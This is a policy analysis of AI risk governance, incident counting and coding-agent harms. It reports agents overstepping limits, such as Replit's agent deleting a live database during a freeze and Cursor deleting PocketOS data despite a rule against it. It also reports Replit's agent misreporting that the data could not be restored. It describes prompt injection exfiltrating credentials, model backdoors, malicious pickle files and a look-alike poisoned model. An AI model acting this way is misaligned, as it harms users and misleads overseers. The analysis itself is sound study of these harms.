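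| Score | For a risk | For a sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention | No mention |
| 2 | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | A few sentences at most, with little on how to govern AI there |
| 3 | Specific measures and procedures, usually a paragraph or more | Explicit duties or controls, usually several sentences |

A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board covers "governance failure" only if it describes how oversight might fail.

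Hung and colleagues call the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3 the breadth of coverage. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. Security weaknesses in AI systems, for example, appear in 332 documents, a breadth of 49 percent. Of these, 73 treat the subject in detail, a depth of 22 percent. These are some of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
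|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 | 29% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | 5% |
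| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

These figures show that officials do pay attention to technical risks. The most mentioned risk is technical, and its definition includes weaknesses in software development toolchains, so it covers much of what could go wrong with model supply chains and orchestration tooling. Many mistakes by coding agents would count as a lack of robustness, which ranks third. The subjects that have alarmed the public rank much lower. Over-reliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, appears in 82 documents, and toxic content, which includes child abuse material, appears in 38. The order might differ in the states, which passed at least a dozen chatbot laws in 2026.

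The depth of 22 percent for system security is weak evidence of neglect, because it is a share of a large number of documents. The 73 documents that treat system security in detail outnumber those for every other risk except governance failure, and the figure for governance failure is doubtful. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model did not understand that category well enough for anyone to rely on its high ranking.

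The scores also cannot distinguish an enforced duty from detailed advice. For example, Hung and colleagues describe documents that direct agencies to draw up a roadmap for system security but give no criteria for judging the result.

There is a stronger case that multi-agent risks are neglected. These risks arise when AI systems interact, and they include failures that cascade from one system to the next. Orchestration tooling connects such systems. Only one federal document in the sample discusses these risks in detail, which may be partly because the sample goes back to 2020, before agents were widely used.

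Most of the other thinly covered risks are economic. Twenty-one documents mention the concentration of power in a few companies, and one discusses it in detail. Sixteen mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, and none discusses it in detail. Yet jobs, the economy and political deception together featured in about half of the news articles in the larger study by Allaham and colleagues. Inequality and employment are mentioned in 36 federal documents, fewer than one would expect if the documents simply followed the news.

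### From coverage to a gap

To compare coverage with risk, Hung and colleagues used the experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability to each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated:

- normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) / 4
- sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector / documents that mention the risk
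- attention divergence = normalised vulnerability − sector share

The experts rated the finance sector's vulnerability to fraud at 5, which rescales to (5 − 1) / 4 = 1.0. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20 percent also mention finance, so the divergence is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. A positive divergence means that the sector's vulnerability is high compared with its share of the documents.

Each sector has 24 such numbers, one for each risk. Hung and colleagues squared them, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large divergences extra weight.

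A second score accounts for depth by replacing the sector share with √(share × D′), where D′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. The 0.1 keeps the product from falling to zero when every mention is brief. If documents on fraud and finance had the same 39 percent depth as documents on finance in general, D′ would be 0.45, coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.45) = 0.30, and the divergence would be 0.70.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
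|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Finance has the largest gap on the first score, and finance and health care have the largest gaps on the second. The median expert called finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet for every broad group of risks, fewer than 30 percent of the documents mention finance. Health care's rank is less stable, because it changed places with national security when Hung and colleagues lowered the 0.1 in the formula to 0.05.

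The 0.80 figure is less exact than it looks, because a rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity. Subtracting one from the other gives zero for an extremely vulnerable sector only if every document on the risk mentions that sector, and nobody would want every bill on fraud to mention banks. Hung and colleagues accept this and present the scores as a relative ranking. Squaring the differences also removes the minus signs, so a sector that gets far more attention than its rating suggests can score as badly as one that gets far less. The composite score therefore measures mismatch in either direction, though this matters little for finance, where the ratings are high and the shares are low.

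The fraud figure may also be mislabeled. The appendix swaps two definitions, printing the one for fraud under the cyberattacks heading and the one for cyberattacks and weapons under the fraud heading. If the document counts follow the definitions rather than the headings, the 20 percent describes documents about cyberattacks and weapons. The result for finance as a whole does not depend on this figure.

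### What the comparison leaves out

The analysis counts every item in AGORA equally, so a bill that died in committee has the same weight as a statute, and a minor provision has the same weight as a major executive order. One enacted item is a section of a flood-forecasting act on a hydrology fellowship, which names AI as a possible research topic. The counts therefore measure what officials and legislators write about, not staff, inspections or enforcement.

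AGORA also omits laws that don't deal with AI directly, which could change the result for the two sectors with the largest gaps, finance and medicine. Banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America. A bank that loses customers' money through a faulty AI model has broken much the same rules as one that loses it through a faulty spreadsheet. Hung and colleagues think AI may bring problems to these sectors that older rules miss, such as decisions nobody can explain, but they did not test this.

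A bill's sector also doesn't reliably show which technology the bill covers. If a bill required companies to keep backups before letting a coding agent change live systems, the model might score it under information, professional services or no sector, depending on whom the bill named. None of the 14 sectors or 24 risks corresponds to coding agents, model supply chains or orchestration tooling. The results for system security and multi-agent risks are the nearest available evidence.

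The classification has had little checking. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

### How the experts judged the risks

The experts' ratings come from a separate project by the same initiative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each person rated only the risks they said they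 knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies added no new AI-specific safeguards:

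| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Federal attention partly matches this list. Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, appears in 251 of the documents Hung and colleagues counted, though only 41 discuss it in detail. Power centralisation, which has almost the same severity, appears in 21.

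The averages in the second column are hard to interpret because the steps between levels are so unequal. For example, a hypothetical risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm (level 3, a loss of between $1 million and $100 million) has the same average severity as one with a 50% chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 50% chance of catastrophe (level 5). But the expected loss is at most $100 million for the first risk and at least $50 billion for the second, which is at least 500 times as much. The probability of catastrophe is the more useful column for anyone worried about rare, very large losses.

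Those probabilities are probably too high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they gave every risk at least 5 percent even when they assumed practical safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The survey's format may also have raised the probabilities, since people asked to divide points among five boxes tend to put something in each.

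Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth when all the participants chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth when people who knew the subject rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may have been more salient to them, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. If the first explanation is right, AI experts are subject to the same bias as everyone else.

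Hung and colleagues used ratings from people who claimed knowledge of each risk, which should reduce, though not remove, the influence of salience on the ratings. Those people read the same news as everyone else and may care most about the risk they work on. If experts rate finance as vulnerable partly because they have read about deepfake scams on bank customers, then salience has shaped both their ratings and the attention being compared with them. The measured gap could be too small for a frightening risk and too large for one that experts talk about more than officials do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia financially supported the ratings study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

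Even accurate ratings would not show how easily each harm could be reduced. The study comes closest to addressing this in its second scenario, in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk. But the survey did not say what the safeguards were or how much they cost, so each expert had to imagine them, and the similar declines may not mean that safeguards work about equally well against every risk.

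### Scores for 21 governance instruments

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a smaller exercise that extends beyond the United States, scored 21 prominent instruments on 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the EU AI Act, an American risk framework and several AI companies' own safety policies. An instrument scored 0 if it did not address a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

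Alignment and control had the highest average of the eight groups of risks, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. Franklin attributes the difference to institutions covering the risks they already have tools for. A laboratory can test its model for dangerous behaviour, but no single body can deal with mass unemployment. Hung and colleagues found a similar contrast in federal documents and offered a similar reason. This explanation is an alternative to salience. If it is right, a technical risk will get attention when it resembles something officials already regulate, even if few voters have heard of it.

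The low average is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging penalises specialised laws, which may be better than broad ones. If 21 laws each dealt perfectly with a different one of the 29 risks and ignored the rest, each would score 3 once and 0 the other 28 times. The average would be 0.10, even though the laws completely solved 21 of the risks.

Franklin also chose instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which favours alignment and control over subjects such as employment. One person assigned the scores, although he published his reasons for others to check. Several of the instruments are company policies, which could hardly score 3 for enforcement because companies don't fine themselves, so including them lowers the enforcement figure.

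### Why incident databases cannot measure the risk

Counting actual harm would avoid relying on experts' opinions. The two best-known public sources are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile, and the OECD's monitor, which uses software to find incidents in the news. By spring 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that had not yet caused harm.

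The trouble is that a database contains only what someone reported:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of being recorded

The chance that a harm reaches an incident database differs greatly between kinds of harm, so the records may not even rank the harms correctly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that an incident has to pass. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass it on. Then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope.

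As with complaints to an agency, small differences at each step compound. A harm with a 90 percent chance of passing each of six filters reaches the database about 53 percent of the time, while one with a 60 percent chance reaches it less than 5 percent of the time.

Incident databases built on news most readily capture dramatic harms to identifiable, English-speaking consumers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that such databases are likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies, such as many failures of coding agents and connectors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that reliance on the media also gives too much weight to large companies in English-speaking countries. The bias affects even subjects that get plenty of coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that sudden, alarming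 events are overrepresented, while slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produce anything to report.

Trends in incident reports over time are no more reliable than comparisons between harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase as public interest in AI grows. Incidents that have become routine, however, may stop making the news. The number of incidents also grows when more people use a product, even if the product is getting safer.

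Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated, mainly from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, how often chatbots had responded badly when users raised suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
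| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

On these estimates, total harm grew much more slowly than the number of entries, and the average conversation became safer. Legislators who saw only the entries would have thought that chatbots were rapidly getting worse. The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT and use OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59 percent probability that use was rising while harm per use fell. They also counted bad responses rather than injuries, and a bad response may do no damage or contribute to a death.

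Such an estimate would be even harder to make for coding agents. Few companies publish how often their agents fail, and existing database entries contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both databases lack logs of what an agent did, details of the system and information about its tools. New reporting requirements may eventually supply some of this information.

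### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Capture–recapture can estimate how many incidents are missing from a pair of lists. Ecologists use the method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list caught 12 of the 40 incidents on the first, or 30 percent. If it catches 30 percent of all incidents, then its 30 entries are 30 percent of the total:

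total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 on neither list. Because only 12 incidents are on both lists, chance affects the estimate a good deal, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident no more likely to appear on the other. Two lists that both draw on the news break this rule, because a widely reported incident will probably be on both and an unreported one on neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. An analyst who fails to notice that two entries describe the same event makes the opposite error. If the true total is 100, the results might be:

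| Situation | Incidents on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 12 | 100 |
| Both lists draw on the news | 20 | 60 |
| The lists are independent, but the analyst misses four matches | 8 | 150 |

In the second case, the lists contain 50 different incidents. The analyst would conclude that only 10 were missing, when 50 were missing.

Some incidents have no chance of appearing on either list, and no calculation can recover them. If companies had settled another 100 failures in secret, the true total would be 200, but the estimate from the independent lists would still be 100.

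Epidemiologists use the method because under-reporting can distort comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people who deployed to the war and 0.38 per 100,000 who did not. The corrected rates were 0.76 and 0.44. The records missed a larger share of cases among those who deployed, so they understated the difference between the groups. A comparison between chatbots and coding agents could be distorted in the same way, and by much more if the chances of being recorded are as unequal as they seem.

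Researchers can also use more than two lists. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates the number of both incidents and deaths from which reporting systems recorded each incident. For AI, the size of each loss would matter just as much, since a thousand incidents that each waste an afternoon may do less harm than one that empties a bank account.

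The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would make a poor pair of lists. Mengesha and colleagues think that the two databases' sources overlap substantially, which would make the estimate too low. The OECD's software also tends to split one story into several entries when articles appear more than four days apart, which makes it harder to match entries across the lists. A news database and a file of insurance claims would work better, because insurers learn of losses whether or not the press covers them.

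## Coding agents

Incident databases contain little evidence of how much harm coding agents do, but there is useful evidence elsewhere. Researchers have counted the software projects that use agents and tested how often agents write insecure code, and reporters have reconstructed several accidents.

### How widely programmers use them

Most professional programmers now seem to use agents every day. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 68 percent of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily at work. Fortune reported in January 2026 that an Anthropic engineer and an OpenAI researcher had stopped writing code by hand. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and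 75 percent in 2026. Human developers review this code, and the figure covers all AI-generated code, not only code from agents.

Google sells AI tools, so independent counts are useful. Researchers have made several by searching GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, for traces that agents leave in a project's files and history.

| Projects | Number | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
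| Older projects, checked in April 2026 | 127,670 | At least 26% |
| Projects created after August 2025, checked in April 2026 | 12,794 | At least 72% |
| Popular, active projects, October 2026 | 22,854 | 26% |
| The most popular of these | 89 | 60% |

The first two rows come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). Many of the new projects in that study were AI tools, whose makers would naturally use agents. The other two rows come from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), which counted only projects with a file of instructions for agents. Any such count is likely to be low. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 contributions made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Searching for known bot accounts, the method most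 adoption studies rely on, found 3.3 percent of them.

None of these studies measured how many agents can change live systems, though the damage an agent can do depends heavily on whether it has that access. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the nearest evidence, a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In it, 81 percent said that their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also reported that 35 percent of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software. It suggests that incidents are common but not that they are serious, since an incident could be anything from a brief slowdown to a lost database.

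### Insecure code that nobody notices

Suppose a coding agent adds an order-tracking page to an online shop. Customers can follow their parcels, but a stranger can also read their addresses. The page appears to work, so the owner has no reason to look further, and the flaw may remain until someone exploits it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested how often agents make such mistakes. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and barely checking the code.) They collected 186 features from open-source projects that human programmers had first written with a security flaw and later repaired. They removed each feature, asked agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security, and tested whether the result worked and was secure. The most successful agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but its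 code was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Warning agents about the likely flaw made their code more secure but reduced the share that worked by about 7 percentage points.

These figures don't show that agents are worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had got wrong, so the original programmers would have scored zero for security. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of AI-written code typically have no matching human code.

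*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares code changes that agents and people proposed to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched 8,933 proposals for eight kinds of suspicious code, such as passwords written into the program, and found at least one kind in 2.9 percent of the agents' proposals and 4.6 percent of the people's. The rate for Claude Code alone was 9.5 percent, though its typical proposal was nearly ten times as long as a person's. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1 percent of the changes they had accepted from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 percent of those from people and 14.5 percent of those from another agent, Devin.

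Pattern searches miss flaws that depend on context, and people may give agents the easier jobs. The agents studied are also more than a year old. Even so, the study compares code from real projects, and it is evidence against the idea that agents are generally more careless than programmers.

But agents with a lower rate of flaws can still produce more flaws if they make more changes. Suppose a company's programmers make 1,000 changes a year. At Kraishan's rate for people, 46 would contain something suspicious. If agents replaced the programmers and made 3,000 changes at a rate of 2.9 percent, 87 would, and reviewers would have three times as many changes to check. At these rates, the number of suspicious changes rises whenever agents make more than about 1.6 times as many changes as people did.

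Flaws may also spread from old code to new. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error that could crash the program. They prepared two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere guarded against the error and one in which it did not. They then asked five agents, including recent ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write the same code in both versions. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower in the versions with unsafe code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 percent to 42 percent.

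Telling the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the difference but did not remove it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70 percent of cases. A routine second check might therefore catch many of these mistakes with little extra work.

In a separate test, agents wrote 96 web applications alongside other applications that they did not need to consult. Insecure ones nearby lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was larger in the C and C++ projects, probably because the agents had to rely more on existing code there. Neither experiment compared the agents with human programmers, who also copy nearby code.

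Sources disagree about whether newer models write code with fewer flaws. Sun and colleagues cite research in which newer models did, while *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45 percent of samples failed security tests and newer models did no better than older ones.

### Damage by the agent itself

An agent with access to a live system can also do damage directly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from plain descriptions. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but Replit's agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered it himself, and Replit began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones. The AI-generated summary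 in the OECD's entry on the incident, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), nevertheless describes the loss as permanent. Anyone who counted such entries without checking them would overstate the damage.

The cause of the December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business is disputed. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system, and that Kiro's solution, to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, saying that someone had set the access permissions wrongly. It said that the outage affected one tool, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. GeekWire adds that the region was in mainland China. Gardhouse and Oueslati call this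 a regional outage of Amazon's cloud, which makes it sound much larger than Amazon says it was.

The two explanations of the cause are compatible, because the deletion required both an agent that would delete the system and excessive permissions that allowed it to. A regulator would benefit most from knowing which of the two is easier to fix. Amazon fixed the permissions by requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

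In April 2026 an agent did more damage to people outside the company that used it. PocketOS makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. Its coding tool, Cursor, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with login details and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The volume held the live database, and Railway, the company's cloud provider, kept the backups on the same volume, so the agent destroyed both in nine seconds.

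According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Meanwhile, rental firms had to reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's system allowed the deletion without confirmation. Many people online blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with important work.

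Safeguards much older than AI would have limited all of this damage. Replit did not separate test data from live data, Amazon's permissions were too broad, and PocketOS had no recent backup stored elsewhere.

An agent can also cause trouble by giving bad advice. In March 2026, a six-hour failure locked shoppers out of the checkout on Amazon's retail site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version that omitted those words. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal guide. If Amazon's account is right, limiting the agent's permissions would not have helped, because a person made the change.

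Near misses seldom become public. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. One said that the company's security team had caught an IT agent trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the other folders. People outside IBM would not normally have heard about the incident.

### Attackers who use an agent's access

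Coding agents are open to prompt injection because they read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, documentation and other people's code. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a case in which instructions hidden in a web page led an agent to send a user's login details to an outside server. The tools themselves can also have flaws. In *AI Coding Tools Need Built-In Security for Agentic Development Era*, Muncaster (2026) mentions a critical flaw found in May 2026 in software for the coding agent Cline. It could have let attackers take control of AI coding tools unnoticed.

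Attackers could cause larger losses than accidental deletions do. An accidental deletion affects whichever company is using the agent, and the company usually notices, whereas an attacker can choose valuable targets, stay hidden and reuse the same method. Neither source estimates how many people attackers have harmed. Ten of the 35 IBM developers raised the danger of attacks on the tools and data connected to their agents, so some professionals take the risk seriously, but this doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

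### Rules that already apply

An ordinary coding agent falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list, but some official guidance specifically addresses coding tools. In October 2024, Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies jointly published recommendations on AI coding assistants. They advised companies to analyse the risks before adopting the tools, have developers check the generated code and expand quality control as output grows. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it when most such tools suggested code rather than running commands on live systems.

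Whether American statutes address coding agents by name is less clear, because the study of 684 federal documents had no category for them. But rules can apply to an agent without naming it, as these examples show:

| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | What it means for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| US Secure Software Development Framework (2022) | Voluntary for most companies | Review and test code, and protect and separate development systems |
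| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Record, test and approve changes to software, whoever or whatever makes them |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish plans for catastrophic risks, such as one incident that causes over $1 billion in damage |

The American framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Its 2024 supplement on AI covers how to develop models securely but not how to check the software that models write.

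The EU's rules for finance, in force since January 2025, are the most demanding of the three. A bank that lets an agent alter its payment system must still test and approve the change. If the bank restores lost data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones that failed. The bank would have trouble meeting that requirement if its backups were on the same volume as its live data, which is how PocketOS lost both. European authorities can also directly supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, included Amazon's cloud business.

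A booking service for car-rental firms has no such supervisor. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy and transport to manage their cybersecurity risks, but it leaves out most small suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act will add duties for makers of software products. Public rules already cover much of what can go wrong with coding agents in large or sensitive organisations, but much less at small companies.

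### What firms already prevent

There is a good argument for leaving the rest to the companies involved instead of passing a new law. Many users of coding agents are professionals who test their code before releasing it. If an agent breaks something, they can often restore the previous version. A company that deletes its own database bears much of the loss, and its contracts with suppliers can settle who pays for the rest.

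The cases partly support this view. Lemkin and PocketOS both got their data back, and Replit and Amazon tightened their safeguards without waiting for a regulator. Projects also set their own rules for agents. Zarzycki estimates that about half of the projects with instruction files tell agents to verify their work before declaring it finished. Developers can improve the models too. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that training an agent to plan and test for unstated security needs helped it complete more tasks securely.

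Written instructions are a weak safeguard. Cursor was operating under a rule against destructive commands when it deleted the PocketOS database. An IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that since an agent can break its rules, "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints." Limiting the agent's permissions or keeping backups it can't reach offers better protection.

Not all users of coding agents are professional programmers. Replit appeals to people because they can use it without knowing how to program. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) collected office automation scripts of the kind a non-expert might request from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and found exploitable flaws in every one. The scripts came from general chatbots rather than coding agents, and Claude Code did the security review, so its mistakes could affect the result.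 But an office worker who asks for such a script is unlikely to review it.

Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. The 35 IBM developers generally put risks to the product and the business ahead of effects such as loss of users' privacy. They hesitated to add safeguards that delayed a release or made the product less useful. All 35 worked for one company, but other developers with deadlines probably have similar priorities.

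The rental firms that used PocketOS lost working time because of decisions by Cursor, Railway and PocketOS. They could try to recover the cost from PocketOS under their contracts, but they probably had no contract with the other two. A driver who arrived to find no record of her booking was even further removed from these companies, because she had booked with a rental firm. Insecure code may harm people whose personal data leaks from a company they have never heard of. Data protection law may help them, but they would first have to find out where the leak began.

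A further problem arises when many companies depend on the same tool. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If the only cause is a flaw in a tool they all use, all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100 and none fails in the rest. The average is ten failures a year in both cases. Each company faces the same 1 percent risk either way, so it has no more reason to pay for prevention when all the companies would fail together.

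For everyone else, the shared failure is much worse. A thousand companies would need emergency help in the same week, and their customers could not easily switch to a competitor. Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Coding agents could fail together in less obvious ways. Of the 17 types of flaw that Kahn and Hastings found, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the three chatbots, so switching between suppliers may not remove a shared weakness. But none of the accidents described above began with a fault that affected many users of the same agent at once.

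### How strong the case for neglect is

There is moderate evidence that regulators neglect the harm coding agents do to third parties, and weak evidence that they neglect most other harm from agents. Insecure code is common, but Kraishan's comparison gives no reason to think that agents write worse code than people do. If governments do too little about insecure code from agents, they probably do too little about insecure software in general, and a law limited to agents would miss most of the problem. Accidental deletions by agents have mostly been small and recoverable, and companies have good reasons to prevent them.

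The case for regulation is stronger where a small supplier's agent can disrupt many customers who cannot check its permissions or backups. Financial firms in the EU already have to take precautions against such disruption, and there seems little reason for a car-rental firm's bookings to depend entirely on its supplier's good sense. The precautions are ordinary and fairly cheap, so a modest public effort might prevent much harm. Heavy regulation of every coding agent would be harder to justify.

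The risk of attacks through agents is the most uncertain. Such attacks could cause the largest losses, particularly through a flaw in a popular tool, but there is too little evidence to estimate how likely that is. Regulators could learn more by finding out how many agents can change live systems and by requiring companies to report serious incidents.

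## Model supply chains

A company usually finds out the same day if its coding agent deletes a database, but it may never find out that a model it uses was tampered with. Someone may have changed the model long before the company got it, and the change may have no effect except in rare cases. Governments pay attention to where models come from, but their most visible measures concern the developer's country.

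### From training data to the dentist's office

The dentist in the earlier example bought a program that turns her dictation into patient notes. The model it uses reached her in several steps, and someone could have interfered at each one.

| Step | What someone could tamper with | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A large company collects training data | Web pages or recordings that the company is likely to collect | The company, if its filters catch them |
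| The company trains the model | The weights, if an insider or intruder can reach them | The company, if it records who changes what |
| It saves the weights in a file | Commands hidden in the file | A security scanner |
| It publishes the file on a hosting site | The file, or the name on a copy | The company, or a user who compares the copy with the original |
| A stranger fine-tunes the model and uploads the result | The weights, the new training data or the description | Probably nobody, unless someone tests for that particular change |
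| A software firm builds the result into a product | The model, whenever the firm updates the product | The firm |

The last column does not include the dentist. She would notice if the program typed nonsense, but probably not if it left a penicillin allergy out of one note in a thousand.

A backdoor is the hardest kind of tampering to find. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally.

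Commands hidden in the file are a simpler danger. Weights are only numbers, but many developers save them with pickle, a Python format that can also store instructions. Opening a pickle file may run those instructions, so a malicious file could steal the software firm's passwords before the model transcribes anything. A newer format, safetensors, prevents this attack by storing only the numbers and their labels, but it doesn't show whether someone has altered the numbers.

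Names on hosting sites can also mislead. As a demonstration in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing while otherwise performing almost as before. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Anyone who misread the name would have downloaded the edited model.

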